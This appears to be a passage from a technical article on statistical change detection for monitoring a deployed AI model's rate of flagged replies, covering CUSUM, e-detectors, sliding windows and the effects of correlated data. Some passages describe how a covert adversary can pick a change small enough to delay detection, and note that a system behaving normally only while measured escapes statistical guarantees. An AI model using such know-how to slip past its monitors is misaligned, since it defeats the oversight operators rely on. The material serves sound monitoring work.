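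Lorden's early work on the problem grew out of collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024). Page had proposed the CUSUM on intuitive grounds. Lorden showed that its detection delay approaches the lower bound as the run length (the average time between false alarms) grows. In 1986, Moustakides proved that the CUSUM, with a slight modification, is exactly optimal for every run length.

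Both results use Lorden's measure of delay, which *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes as the longest average delay the rule can have, whatever the earlier observations were. For a CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero when the change begins. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder measure, which still assumes the worst starting time for the change but averages over all histories that have not yet caused an alarm. The two measures are equal for a CUSUM that starts at zero, because the sum is also zero when the change begins at the first reply. If the change begins much later, the sum is usually slightly above zero, which shortens the average delay. For a rise to 2% and a run length of a million, the delay falls from about 1,800 replies to roughly 1,700, so the worst case is not very pessimistic here.

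Albert Shiryaev had solved another version of the problem in the early 1960s, in which the change starts at a random time. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) sets out the solution. If a change has the same small probability of starting at each reply, the rule is to calculate the probability that it has already happened, given the replies so far, and raise an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. No other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm. But the operator has to specify the chance of a change at each reply, and few operators of a deployed model could justify a number. As that chance approaches zero, Shiryaev's statistic becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which doesn't require one.

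### A better estimate for small changes

Lorden's bound can be badly wrong when the change is small. For a rise from 1% to 1.1% and an average run length of 10,000 replies, it gives a minimum delay of 188,000 replies. This can't be the true minimum, because a timer that sounded an alarm every 10,000 replies, whatever the assistant did, would have the same run length and would sound within 10,000 replies of any change. The bound is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as the run length grows without limit while the size of the change stays the same.

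A closer estimate comes from treating the CUSUM as a series of Wald tests. Each test starts at zero and ends either at the threshold h, with an alarm, or at a point −ε just below zero, where the sum resets and the next test begins. The average time to an alarm is the average length of one test divided by the probability that it ends at h. Under the baseline, Wald's approximations put that probability at about ε/(eʰ − 1) and the average length at about ε[1 − h/(eʰ − 1)]/D₀. The ε cancels in the division, which leaves

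average run length ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / D₀

The same steps for changed behaviour give

detection delay ≈ (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / D₁

R. A. Khan published these formulas in 1978, and they appear in David Siegmund's 1985 textbook on sequential analysis. They are often called a diffusion approximation because they are exact for a sum that moves continuously and so never jumps past its threshold.

For a rise to 2% and one false alarm per million replies, the first formula gives eʰ − h − 1 = 1,000,000 × 0.00312, or about 3,120, so h is 8.05. The second then gives a delay of 7.05 / 0.00391, or about 1,800 replies. Lorden's bound gives 3,500 because it counts only log γ, or 13.82 nats, as the evidence needed. Since h is close to log(γD₀), the second formula counts about log γ + log D₀ − 1, which is 13.82 − 5.77 − 1 = 7.05 nats. The last two terms don't depend on γ, so they become negligible as γ grows, but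 the bound comes within 10% of the approximate delay only when γ reaches around 10³² replies.

The table gives approximate detection delays for both methods when applied to the assistant. The delays assume independent replies, a known baseline of 1% and a CUSUM designed for exactly the rise being detected.

| New flag rate | Divergence D₁ (nats per reply) | Lorden's bound, one false alarm per million replies | Approximate delay, one false alarm per million replies | Approximate delay, one false alarm per 10,000 replies |
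|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 96 | 70 | 39 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 330 | 220 | 110 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 3,500 | 1,800 | 670 |
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 13,000 | 5,400 | 1,500 |
| 1.1% | 0.000049 | 280,000 | 61,000 | 5,500 |

The formulas ignore overshoot, although a single flag moves the sum by 0.69 in the CUSUM for 2% and by 2.30 in the one for 10%. Overshoot lengthens both the run length and the delay at a given threshold, so the two errors partly cancel when the run length is fixed. The formulas can be checked against a simulation in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) of a stream of yes-or-no scores whose rate rose from 50% to 60%, with an average run length of 500. Over 5,000 repetitions at each of several onsets, the best possible CUSUM had an average delay of 91 observations at the worst onset. The diffusion approximation gives 84 for the same case, and Lorden's bound gives 309.

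Individual delays vary widely around these averages. Xie and colleagues illustrate the CUSUM with normally distributed data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change, which was lucky, since the formulas give an average delay of about 230. When they lowered the threshold to 1, the same data produced a false alarm at observation 112, which was to be expected, since the formulas give an average run length of only about 140 at that threshold.

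*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that, under conditions that hold for several common distributions, the diffusion formulas become exact as the change shrinks. The paper considers an attacker who knows the run length γ and chooses a change small enough to stay hidden. The delay depends on the product γD₀. If the product is large, the delay is roughly log(γD₀) / D₁. If it is around one or smaller, the delay is of the same order as the run length, and an alarm is weak evidence that anything has changed. The last entry in the table is such a case, with a product of about 0.5 and a delay more than half as long as the average time between false alarms.

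Small changes can also do more total damage before the alarm. A rise to 10% adds about 6 flagged replies before the CUSUM detects it, a rise to 2% adds 18, and a rise to 1.1% adds 61. By the same approximation, the total peaks at about 76, for a rise to just over 1.03%. Ramtin and colleagues show that this maximum grows with the square root of the run length, so allowing a false alarm every 10,000 replies instead of every million would cut it to about a tenth.

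A better score can shorten the delay without adding false alarms. Suppose the company improves its classifier so that it flags only 0.1% of normal replies, and the same misbehaviour still raises the rate by one percentage point, to 1.1%. At one false alarm per million replies, the delay falls from 1,800 replies to about 480. Keeping the old classifier and accepting a hundred times as many false alarms would shorten the delay by less. Itkin proves a related result for detectors that add up a score other than the true log-likelihood ratio. Such a score captures only part of the available divergence, and the delay grows in proportion, so a score that captures half the divergence takes about twice as long to detect a change.

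### From replies to clock time

The formulas give the delay as a number of replies, so the delay in hours depends on traffic. The next table converts the approximate delays to hours for a rate of one false alarm per million replies.

| New flag rate | 10,000 replies an hour | 500 replies an hour | 100 replies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 seconds | 8 minutes | 17 hours |
| 2% | 11 minutes | 3.6 hours | 18 days |
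| 1.1% | 6 hours | 5 days | 20 months |
| Average time between false alarms | 4 days | 12 weeks | 27 years |

The bottom row shows that the same run length suits some services but not others. At the quietest service, the monitor would raise a false alarm only once in 27 years, which is rarer than the operator needs. If the operator accepts one every 10,000 replies, or about every 100 days, the delay in detecting a rise to 2% falls from 18 days to a week.

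Comparing services at the same number of false alarms a year is fairer. At one false alarm a year, the busiest service detects a rise to 2% in about 18 minutes, the assistant with 500 replies an hour in 4.4 hours, and the quietest in about 10 days. The busiest service needs a higher threshold because it has more observations that could trigger a false alarm, but the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of traffic, while the rate at which evidence arrives grows in proportion to traffic. An operator with little traffic has to accept long delays, find a more informative score, or generate more observations, such as by sending test prompts.

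### When the new behaviour is unknown

Operators rarely know in advance how large a change will be, and a CUSUM designed for the wrong size of change can be slow. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 2% takes about 130 replies to detect a rise to 10%, while one designed for 10% takes 70. If the rate rises only to 1.1%, the average reply still lowers the 2% design's sum, so it raises an alarm only after a chance run of flags. This takes more than 200,000 replies on average, compared with 61,000 for a CUSUM designed for 1.1%.

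Shin and colleagues developed e-detectors for this problem. An e-detector extends the gambler's bets from testing to change detection. Before each reply, the gambler receives one new dollar and starts a new bet with it, so there is always a bet that began close to the onset. Let Lₙ be the factor by which reply n multiplies each stake. The gambler's total wealth is

M₀ = 0, Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic again. While behaviour is normal, the bets make no profit on average, so the gambler's expected wealth when they stop is at most the expected number of dollars received, under any stopping rule. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector by this property.

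Suppose the alarm sounds when the gambler's wealth reaches γ dollars. At a false alarm the gambler holds at least γ dollars, but the average wealth at that point can't exceed the average number of dollars received, which is one per reply. The average number of replies before a false alarm is therefore at least γ. This argument requires only that, given everything so far, the chance of a flag on the next normal reply is never above 1%. The replies don't have to be independent, and the flag rate doesn't have to be constant.

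To cover unknown changes, the gambler again splits each dollar among bets on several rates. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the same threshold still works. Shin and colleagues bound the extra evidence that the split requires. If the operator knows only that the new rate lies between 1.1% and 10%, a run length of a million requires at most 19.9 nats, 44% more than the 13.8 required without the split. Narrowing the range to between 2% and 10% lowers the bound by less than one nat, so the operator gains little by guessing a narrow range.

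In the simulation with rates of 50% and 60%, the CUSUM that knew the new rate had a worst average delay of 91 observations. The other methods knew only that the new rate was between 51% and 99%. The usual approach, which re-estimates the new rate from the data for every possible onset, had a worst average delay of 124 observations, and the e-detectors fell between the two. Not knowing the new rate therefore lengthened the worst average delay by at most about a third. When the change came late, the e-detector that adds up all the bets was often faster on average than the CUSUM that knew the rate.

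Another version follows only the most successful bet, as a CUSUM does. A threshold of γ also keeps false alarms within the limit for this version, but it is much higher than necessary. For a known rise to 2% and a run length of a million, the threshold is 13.8 nats when 8.05 would be enough, which increases the delay from 1,800 replies to about 3,300. However, the lower threshold requires a precise model of normal behaviour. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the bets when no such model exists. They compared the two versions on eight seasons of points differences from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved after LeBron James returned in 2014. With the same threshold, set for at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the sum detected the improvement in March 2015 and the single best bet detected it in February 2016.

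The gambler can also keep the e-process's stricter guarantee, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The starting stakes must then total at most one dollar over the monitor's whole life, so later bets must start with less. If the bet at reply j starts with 1/[j(j + 1)] dollars, one placed after a million normal replies starts with a trillionth of a dollar. At a 2% flag rate, it needs about 7,000 replies just to grow to one dollar. The delay grows with the number of normal replies before the change, but only logarithmically.

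All these versions need an upper limit on the normal flag rate. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends the method to cases where the operator knows only that the normal and changed distributions belong to the same broad class.

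## How long should the window of observations be?

An operator can count flags over a fixed number of replies, instead of keeping a running sum, and raise an alarm when the count is too high. The control chart on batches of 1,000 replies works this way, and so does any dashboard that shows "flag rate over the last hour". A longer window averages out more chance variation, so it reveals smaller changes, but it takes longer to fill.

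### The length that a given change requires

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's online statistics handbook, gives the usual formula for detecting a rise in a rate:

N = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

In a window of N independent replies with a true flag rate p, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). The alarm threshold lies z_α standard deviations above p₀, the flag rate before the change, where z_α depends on the permitted probability of a false alarm (1.645 for 5%, 3.09 for 0.1%). The flag rate after the change, p₁, must lie at least a further z_β standard deviations above the threshold, where z_β depends in the same way on the permitted probability of a miss. The gap p₁ − p₀ must therefore be at least the sum of these two distances. Both distances are proportional to 1/√N, so the required N depends on the inverse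 square of the gap.

NIST gives the example of a production line where 10% of items are defective and the manager wants to detect a rise to 20%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, the manager needs to inspect 102 items. Correcting for counts being whole numbers adds 10 items (1 divided by the difference between the two defect rates), for a total of 112. At the same error rates and before the correction, detecting a doubling in flagged replies from 1% to 2% takes about 1,180 replies, because flags are ten times rarer than the defects. With both error rates at 5%, it takes 1,550 replies, the size of the fixed-sample test that Wald's test improved on.

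Halving the size of the change to be detected roughly quadruples the window needed. With a baseline flag rate of 1% and both error rates at 5%, detecting a rise to 1.5% takes about 5,300 replies, 3.4 times as many as detecting a rise to 2%. Detecting a rise to 1.25% takes about 19,200 replies, 3.6 times as many again. The ratio stays a little below four because the number of flags varies less when the flag rate is lower.

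The same relation gives the smallest change that a window of a given length can detect. *Kes Sigma Data Challenge* calculates how far radiation must rise above a background of 28 counts a second to exceed a strict threshold of five standard deviations. The required rise is 108% with a one-second window, 31% with ten seconds, 12% with one minute, and 5.5% with five minutes.

### Two windows on the same stream

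Suppose the assistant's operator tests each window once, when it is full, and then starts a new one. To average one false alarm per million replies, the operator can allow each window a false-alarm probability equal to its length in replies divided by a million, which is 0.02% for 200 replies and 0.18% for 1,800.

NIST's formula uses the normal curve, which is unreliable at such small probabilities when flags are rare. For a 200-reply window, the formula gives a threshold of 7 flags, which would cause a false alarm every 47,000 replies. Exact binomial probabilities give a threshold of 9. The table uses exact probabilities and assumes that the change begins at the start of a window.

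| | 200-reply window | 1,800-reply window |
|---|---|---|
| Flags expected at the 1% baseline | 2 | 18 |
| Flags that raise an alarm | 9 | 32 |
| Average replies between false alarms | 940,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Chance that one window detects a jump to 10% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Average delay, jump to 10% | 200 replies | 1,800 replies |
| Chance that one window detects a rise to 2% | 2.0% | 77% |
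| Average delay, rise to 2% | 9,900 replies | 2,330 replies |

At 500 replies an hour, the short window detects the jump to 10% in 24 minutes but takes about 20 hours to detect the rise to 2%. Its alarm threshold is 4.5 times the normal count, which a doubled flag rate rarely reaches. The long window detects the rise to 2% in under five hours, because its threshold is only 1.8 times the normal count and a doubled rate usually exceeds that. A CUSUM designed for the rise to 2% detects it in about 1,800 replies, or 3.6 hours.

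The operator can shorten these delays by raising the alarm as soon as the count reaches the threshold, without waiting for the window to fill. This adds no false alarms, because the count can't go down within a window. For a jump to 10%, the delay falls to about 90 replies with the short window and 320 with the long one. For the rise to 2%, the delay falls to about 2,020 replies with the long window and hardly changes with the short one.

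### Dilution

Most changes begin partway through a window, so the window also contains normal replies from before the change, which dilute the evidence. Suppose the flag rate rises to 2% when 750 replies remain in an 1,800-reply window. The expected number of flags in that window is then 25.5 instead of 36, and the chance of reaching the 32 needed for an alarm drops from 77% to about 12%. The alarm usually comes no earlier than the end of the next window. If the operator tests only full windows, the average delay in this example is about 2,800 replies, which is close to the worst case.

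Dilution is much worse if the window keeps growing. Suppose an operator tests the total number of flags since launch and raises an alarm when it is four standard deviations above its expected value. If the rate jumps to 10% after 10,000 normal replies, the alarm comes about 450 replies later. After a million normal replies, the same jump takes about 4,400 replies to detect, because the total's standard deviation is ten times as large.

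*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) shows both problems on simulated, normally distributed data. A window of the latest 50 observations quickly detected a rise of one standard deviation in the mean, but failed to detect a rise of a fifth of a standard deviation in the 1,000 observations that followed. A test on all the data since the start became slow to detect even the large rise once thousands of extra observations preceded it.

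### Sliding windows

A sliding window always holds the latest replies. When a new reply arrives, the oldest one drops out, and the operator tests the count again. The delay no longer depends on where a boundary falls, but the monitor has to store every result in the window so that it can subtract each one when its reply drops out.

Two consecutive sliding windows of 200 replies share 199 of them, so their tests are far from independent. If one window has nine flags by chance, the next probably has nine as well, and false alarms come in clusters. An operator who ignores the overlap can go wrong in either direction:

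- Keeping the threshold of 9 from the separate windows causes a false alarm about every 170,000 replies instead of every 940,000, because a cluster of flags that used to straddle a boundary now falls inside some window.
- Treating every test as independent leads to a threshold of 12. False alarms then come only about once in 22 million replies, and the monitor loses much of its power.

A standard approximation for overlapping counts gives a threshold of 10, with a false alarm about every 760,000 replies. For a sliding window of 1,800 replies, the threshold is 35 instead of 32. Sliding lets even this long window respond quickly to large changes. After the flag rate jumps to 10%, the count reaches 35 within about 190 replies on average, because the window already contains about 18 flags.

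Hospitals and health agencies face a similar problem when they watch for a rise in deaths or birth defects. The dissertation *Univariate and Multivariate Surveillance Methods for Detecting Increases in Incidence Rates* finds that, on yes-or-no data, a CUSUM tends to detect increases more effectively than a sliding-window count. The sliding window is easier to understand, because its result is a simple count such as "10 flags in the last 200 replies".

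### Weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average replaces the sharp edge of the window with a gradual fade. After each observation Yₙ, the monitor updates one number:

Zₙ = λYₙ + (1 − λ)Zₙ₋₁

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Each later step multiplies an observation's influence by 1 − λ. The monitor stores only Z, and each update takes a couple of multiplications. Once the starting value's influence has faded, Z varies as much as a plain average of (2 − λ)/λ observations, so λ effectively sets the window length. To match an 1,800-reply window, the operator would set λ at about 0.0011, and each reply's weight would halve after about 620 more replies.

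Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated detection delays for normally distributed data. The table shows some of them, with limits that allow one false alarm per 500 observations. A weight of 1 means testing each observation alone.

| Shift in the mean | Delay with λ = 1 | Delay with λ = 0.25 | Delay with λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 201 | 48 | 29 |
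| 1 standard deviation | 55 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

A weighted average with a small weight takes about one more observation to detect a large shift, but many fewer to detect a small one. Lucas and Saccucci conclude that a weighted average performs about as well as a CUSUM. Unlike a CUSUM, it doesn't reset, so a spell with unusually few flags leaves it below the baseline and delays the next alarm. Lucas and Saccucci's limits assume normally distributed data, so for rare flags the operator would have to set the limit by simulation or exact calculation.

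### Several windows at once

An operator can run a short window to catch large changes and a long one to catch small changes. As with repeated tests, the false-alarm rates add up, so each window needs a higher threshold than it would alone.

For the assistant, raising each window's threshold by one flag, to 10 and 33, is enough. The short window then raises a false alarm every 5 million replies and the long one every 2 million, so the pair raises one about every 1.4 million. The pair detects a jump to 10% in about 200 replies and a rise to 2% in at most about 2,500. The long window alone, with its lower threshold, took 2,330 replies to detect the smaller change, so using both windows delays that detection by fewer than 200 replies and lets the operator detect large changes quickly.

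Changes sized between those the two windows are designed to detect are still caught late. A rise to 4%, for example, is too small for the short window to detect reliably, and the long window triggers an alarm only once its count reaches 33. Adding more windows fills such gaps, but each one raises the thresholds a little further.

### Testing every possible onset

Taken to its limit, this approach tests every window that ends at the latest reply. The operator needs a common scale for windows of different lengths, and the likelihood ratio supplies one. If a window contains a flagged replies and b unflagged ones, its observed flag rate is p̂ = a/(a + b), and the evidence for a rise to that rate is

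a log(p̂/p₀) + b log[(1 − p̂)/(1 − p₀)]

Nine flags in 200 replies and 36 flags in 1,800 replies are about equally strong evidence, at 6.7 and 7.0 nats. The generalised likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when the largest log-likelihood ratio over all windows with a raised flag rate passes a threshold. It doesn't require choosing a window length or guessing the new rate. In its simplest form, however, the number of calculations grows with each reply, reaching a million for the millionth.

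Engineers working on navigation systems limited the computation in the 1970s by searching only onsets within the last M observations. How to choose M remained an open problem for about twenty years. Xie, Moustakides and Xie note in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) that M has to be at least as long as the detection delay. If M is 200, for instance, a rise to 2% supplies an average of only 0.8 nats of evidence before the oldest replies drop out of the search, so the total reaches the threshold only by chance.

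The statistician Tze Leung Lai found a set of windows that covers small changes without testing every length, and he describes the results in his 2001 survey, *Sequential Analysis*. If the operator knows the size of the change, a single sliding window is enough. Its length should be slightly more than Lorden's bound, log γ / D₁, where γ is the average run length. The test then approaches the efficiency of a CUSUM as γ grows. For a rise to 2% at one false alarm per million replies, the window should hold at least 3,500 replies, about twice the CUSUM's delay.

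When the size of the change is unknown, Lai's rule tests every window length up to some M, then only lengths that grow by a constant factor b, up to the run length γ. With M at 200, b at 1.1 and γ at a million, the operator tests 200 short windows and 90 long ones after each reply, instead of a million. Asymptotically, skipping lengths adds no delay in detecting large changes. For a small change, the best window may fall between two tested lengths, and the delay can then be up to b times as long, which is 10% longer here. Doubling the length each time would leave only 13 long windows but could double the delay. The monitor must still store a million past results, which take up 125 kilobytes at one bit each. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Quality Control and Dynamical Systems*, Lai's 1995 paper on such rules, describes them as nearly optimal under several criteria.

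Xie, Moustakides and Xie's own method needs, by their reckoning, at most a tenth of the computation of the window-limited test. It estimates the new rate from the latest w observations, then uses that estimate in the ordinary CUSUM update for the next observation. The CUSUM carries the older evidence forward, so w can be much shorter than the detection delay. However, a shorter window makes the estimate noisier. After a rise to 2%, 200 replies contain about four flags on average, but often only two or as many as six. A short w therefore hurts detection of small changes most. The paper also offers a version that runs several values of w in parallel, so the operator doesn't have to choose one.

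Romano, Eckley and colleagues developed FOCuS, an algorithm that finds the exact maximum over all windows without having to limit the search. It discards any onset that can never again be the best explanation of the data. On a graph of the total number of flags against the number of replies, a likely onset is a point where the line turns upwards, and only the corners of the tightest outline around the graph can ever be the best candidate. Few onsets remain because the number of corners grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of observations. At the millionth observation, the algorithm evaluates about 15 simple curves on average, and the program processes a million observations in under a second on an ordinary computer.

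FOCuS was originally designed for normally distributed data. *A Log-Linear Non-Parametric Online Changepoint Detection Algorithm based on Functional Pruning* (2023) gives a version for yes-or-no data, which stores only the numbers of flagged and unflagged replies since each possible onset it has not ruled out. *focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) provides free software in R and Python that covers this case and several others, and can also estimate the baseline from the stream. For a single stream of flags, computing time is no longer a good reason to use only one window length. Small changes still take a long time to detect, as they do with any method.

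### A window that sets its own length

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, take a different approach with ADWIN, whose window grows while the data look stable and shrinks when they change. After each reply, ADWIN splits its window into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the flag rates of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it discards the older part, and the operator can treat that as an alarm. The limit in the basic version is

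ε = √[ log(4n/δ) / (2m) ], with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ is the permitted probability of a mistaken cut at any one step. ADWIN uses the older part as its baseline, so it needs no separate estimate. An efficient version summarises older data in blocks of increasing size, so its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the window's length.

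ADWIN's basic limit, like a confidence sequence that ignores the variance, is poorly suited to rare flags. With δ at 5%, ADWIN would need more than 80,000 replies after the change to detect a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 2%. A second version of the limit, which uses the variance observed in the window, needs about 5,600 if the change follows a million normal replies. That is still three times as many as a CUSUM designed for that rise needs. ADWIN is also slow when a change comes soon after the start, because the older part of the window is then too short for a reliable comparison. Because δ applies to each step, the operator has to measure the average time between false alarms on normal traffic.

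### Choosing a length

Before calculating anything, the operator has to decide the smallest change worth detecting and how many false alarms staff can handle. Lucas and Saccucci recommend the same order for weighted averages: the operator specifies the average run length and the size of the shift, looks up the weight with the shortest delay, and then checks how that weight performs on other shifts. Lucas and Saccucci advise against choosing the weight that best predicts past data, because the monitor has to guard against changes that haven't happened yet.

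For separate windows, the sample-size formula gives the window length N once the false-alarm probability per window is set to N/γ. Because N appears on both sides of the equation, the operator tries a value and adjusts it until the two sides agree. The table gives the resulting window lengths for the assistant, with an 80% chance that the first full window after the change raises an alarm.

| Smallest rise worth detecting | One false alarm per million replies | One false alarm per 100,000 replies |
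|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1,700 replies | 1,200 replies |
| 1% to 1.5% | 5,100 replies | 3,300 replies |
| 1% to 1.25% | 15,200 replies | 8,500 replies |

In the middle column, halving the rise to be detected triples the window instead of quadrupling it, because an operator who tests less often can allow a higher false-alarm probability at each test. Tolerating ten times as many false alarms shortens the window by only 30% to 45%, so the choice of the smallest rise to detect deserves the most thought. At 500 replies an hour, the window takes 30 hours to fill for a rise to 1.25%, compared with three and a half hours for a rise to 2%.

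These lengths are starting points. The operator should set the threshold from exact binomial probabilities, then work out the detection delay for a jump to 5% or 10%. If that delay is too long, adding a second, shorter window has fewer drawbacks than shortening the first.

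## What goes wrong when observations are correlated or normal behaviour shifts?

The calculations so far mostly assume that replies are independent, that the operator knows the normal flag rate, and that this rate stays constant. Real traffic violates all three assumptions, which usually causes more false alarms than the operator planned for.

### Why outputs depend on each other

A language model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, so scores for neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together. Steps in an agent's run are correlated too, because a hard task makes errors more likely at every step. Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models perform worse on long tasks when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, and that performance improved when the context held only the latest turns. According to *Context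 Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

Replies to different users are closer to independent, but one user may send dozens of similar requests. Xie notes that users also adapt their prompts to earlier replies. Even separate answers to the same prompt are correlated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. For one flagged prompt, about half of the sampled responses failed, so sampling that prompt repeatedly would have produced a cluster of failures.

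### Effective sample size

The effective sample size of a set of correlated scores is the number of independent scores that would estimate their average equally well. Take a cluster of m scores, such as the flags for one user, in which each score has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is mσ² from the scores themselves plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Compared with independent scores, the variance is larger by a factor of

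1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this factor the design effect, and dividing the number of scores by it gives the effective sample size. For clusters of 50 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so 1,800 replies are worth about 305 independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 is large enough that, once the classifier has flagged one reply to a user, any other reply to that user has an 11% chance of being flagged instead of 1%.

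In a time series, correlation usually fades with distance. If neighbouring scores have correlation ρ, scores two places apart ρ², and so on, the effective sample size of n scores is

n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, 1,800 observations are worth 600.

Measured correlations vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size to 407. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analysed people's votes between models on Arena, where prompts rarely repeat, and found that allowing for correlation within prompts made almost no difference.

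The same paper shows that collecting more data from one cluster adds only a limited amount of information. At a correlation of 0.1, the replies to one user never provide more information than 10 independent replies, however many requests the user sends.

### The effect on false alarms

The table shows approximately how dependence between flags affects false alarms in the separate 1,800-reply window, which has an alarm threshold of 32 flags. The normal flag rate is 1% in every row.

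| Dependence between flags | Effective sample size | Normal windows that raise an alarm | Average replies between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 0.17% | 1,050,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring replies | 600 | 5% | 37,000 |
| Users who each send 50 requests in a row, correlation 0.1 | 305 | 10% | 18,000 |

At 500 replies an hour, the last row means a false alarm every day and a half instead of every 12 weeks.

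One of two general remedies that Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015) describe from industrial process control is to widen the limits to match the true variance. To restore one false alarm per million replies in the last row, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 32 flags to about 60. A window at a 2% flag rate would then trigger the alarm less than 10% of the time, down from 77%.

The operator can estimate the true variance from normal traffic. For test questions that come in related groups, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that adds the products of deviations within each group to the usual variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) finds in simulations that correcting the sample size isn't enough when a few people write many texts each. The interval must also allow for the small number of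 people, because a few people provide little information about how much people differ.

The other remedy is to subtract the part of each score that earlier scores predict and test the remainder. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) considers a series in which each value equals a constant plus λ times the previous value plus independent noise. Subtracting λ times the previous value leaves independent observations. If the change affects the constant but not λ, an ordinary CUSUM on these remainders is optimal again.

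This restores the false-alarm rate but not the lost information. When λ is 0.5, a lasting rise in the scores is half as large in the remainders, but the variance of the remainders is only a quarter lower than that of the scores. The divergence per observation is therefore a third of what independent scores would give (0.5² / 0.75), which matches the drop from 1,800 observations to 600, and detection takes roughly three times as long.

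For flags, the equivalent is to set the odds of each bet using the probability of a flag given the past. A ticket that pays double for a flag and is fair at a flag rate of 1% is no longer fair if a user's earlier flag has raised the probability to 11%. It then returns $1.10 per dollar on average, so the gambler's wealth can grow large while nothing is wrong. At 11%, a fair ticket would pay 2 for a flag and 0.78/0.89 otherwise. A simpler solution is to treat each cluster as one unit. Sadhuka and colleagues do this with complete agent runs, which can be independent of each other even though the steps within them are not.

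### A baseline estimated from too little data

Most operators also have to estimate the baseline, and its errors affect every later test. Helm and colleagues give the exact result for a control chart with limits k standard deviations from the mean, when both quantities come from w independent, normally distributed observations:

false-alarm rate = P( |t| > k √(w / (w + 1)) )

Here t follows Student's t-distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. With k = 3, the false-alarm rate rises from the usual 0.27% to 0.31% for a baseline of 200 observations, 0.9% for 20, and 1.9% for 10.

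These rates are averages over all the baselines the operator might have drawn. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) argues that the average is often the wrong measure to rely on, because an operator estimates the baseline once and then runs the chart with that estimate for a long time.

Suppose the assistant's operator counts 100 flags in 10,000 replies and sets the baseline at 1%. The standard error is 0.1 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 0.9% or 1.1%. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 2%, with an intended average run length of a million replies, would actually average about 5.6 million or 230,000 respectively. Estimating the baseline from 100,000 replies, which takes more than eight days, reduces the standard error to 0.03 points. If the true rate is one standard error above that estimate, the average run length is still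 only about 630,000. Correlation makes the estimate less precise, because at a design effect of 5.9 the original 10,000 replies carry only as much information as 1,700 independent ones.

The 2011 paper's remedy is to resample the reference data many times, measure how far the estimate could be off, and set the threshold so that the target run length is very likely to hold for the baseline in use. This protection lengthens the detection delay.

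### When the inputs change and the model doesn't

Suppose 10% of the assistant's requests concern computer security, and the classifier flags 5.5% of the replies to these and 0.5% of all other replies, so the overall rate is 1%. If security questions rise to 30% of traffic, because a new customer signs up or different people use the service at night, the overall rate doubles to 2%. Every monitor of the overall rate will eventually raise an alarm, even though the model has not changed.

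A change in the inputs can also hide a change in the model. If both rates doubled while the security questions stopped, the overall rate would still be 1%.

To tell the two apart, the operator can monitor the mix of requests separately from the flag rate for each type of request. Xie similarly suggests that the useful question for language models is whether the distribution of a score given the past has changed. In the CUSUM, the single baseline of 1% becomes 5.5% for security questions and 0.5% for the rest. A busy night for security questions then adds no evidence of a change on average, but a rise in the flag rate within either type does. The categories have to be narrow enough that the requests within each are similar, because a shift towards harder security questions would otherwise still look like a change in the model.

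An operator can rule out users as the cause of a change in a model's answers by sending a fixed set of probe prompts every few hours, as Stability Monitor does. The answers may still vary at random from one round to the next. The probes reveal only changes that affect the chosen questions, and some correct answers change with the world, such as the answer to a question about today's weather. No statistical guarantee covers a system that behaves normally only while someone is measuring it.

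### Testing without a known baseline

Conformal test martingales avoid estimating a baseline distribution. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use them to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. The method has three steps:

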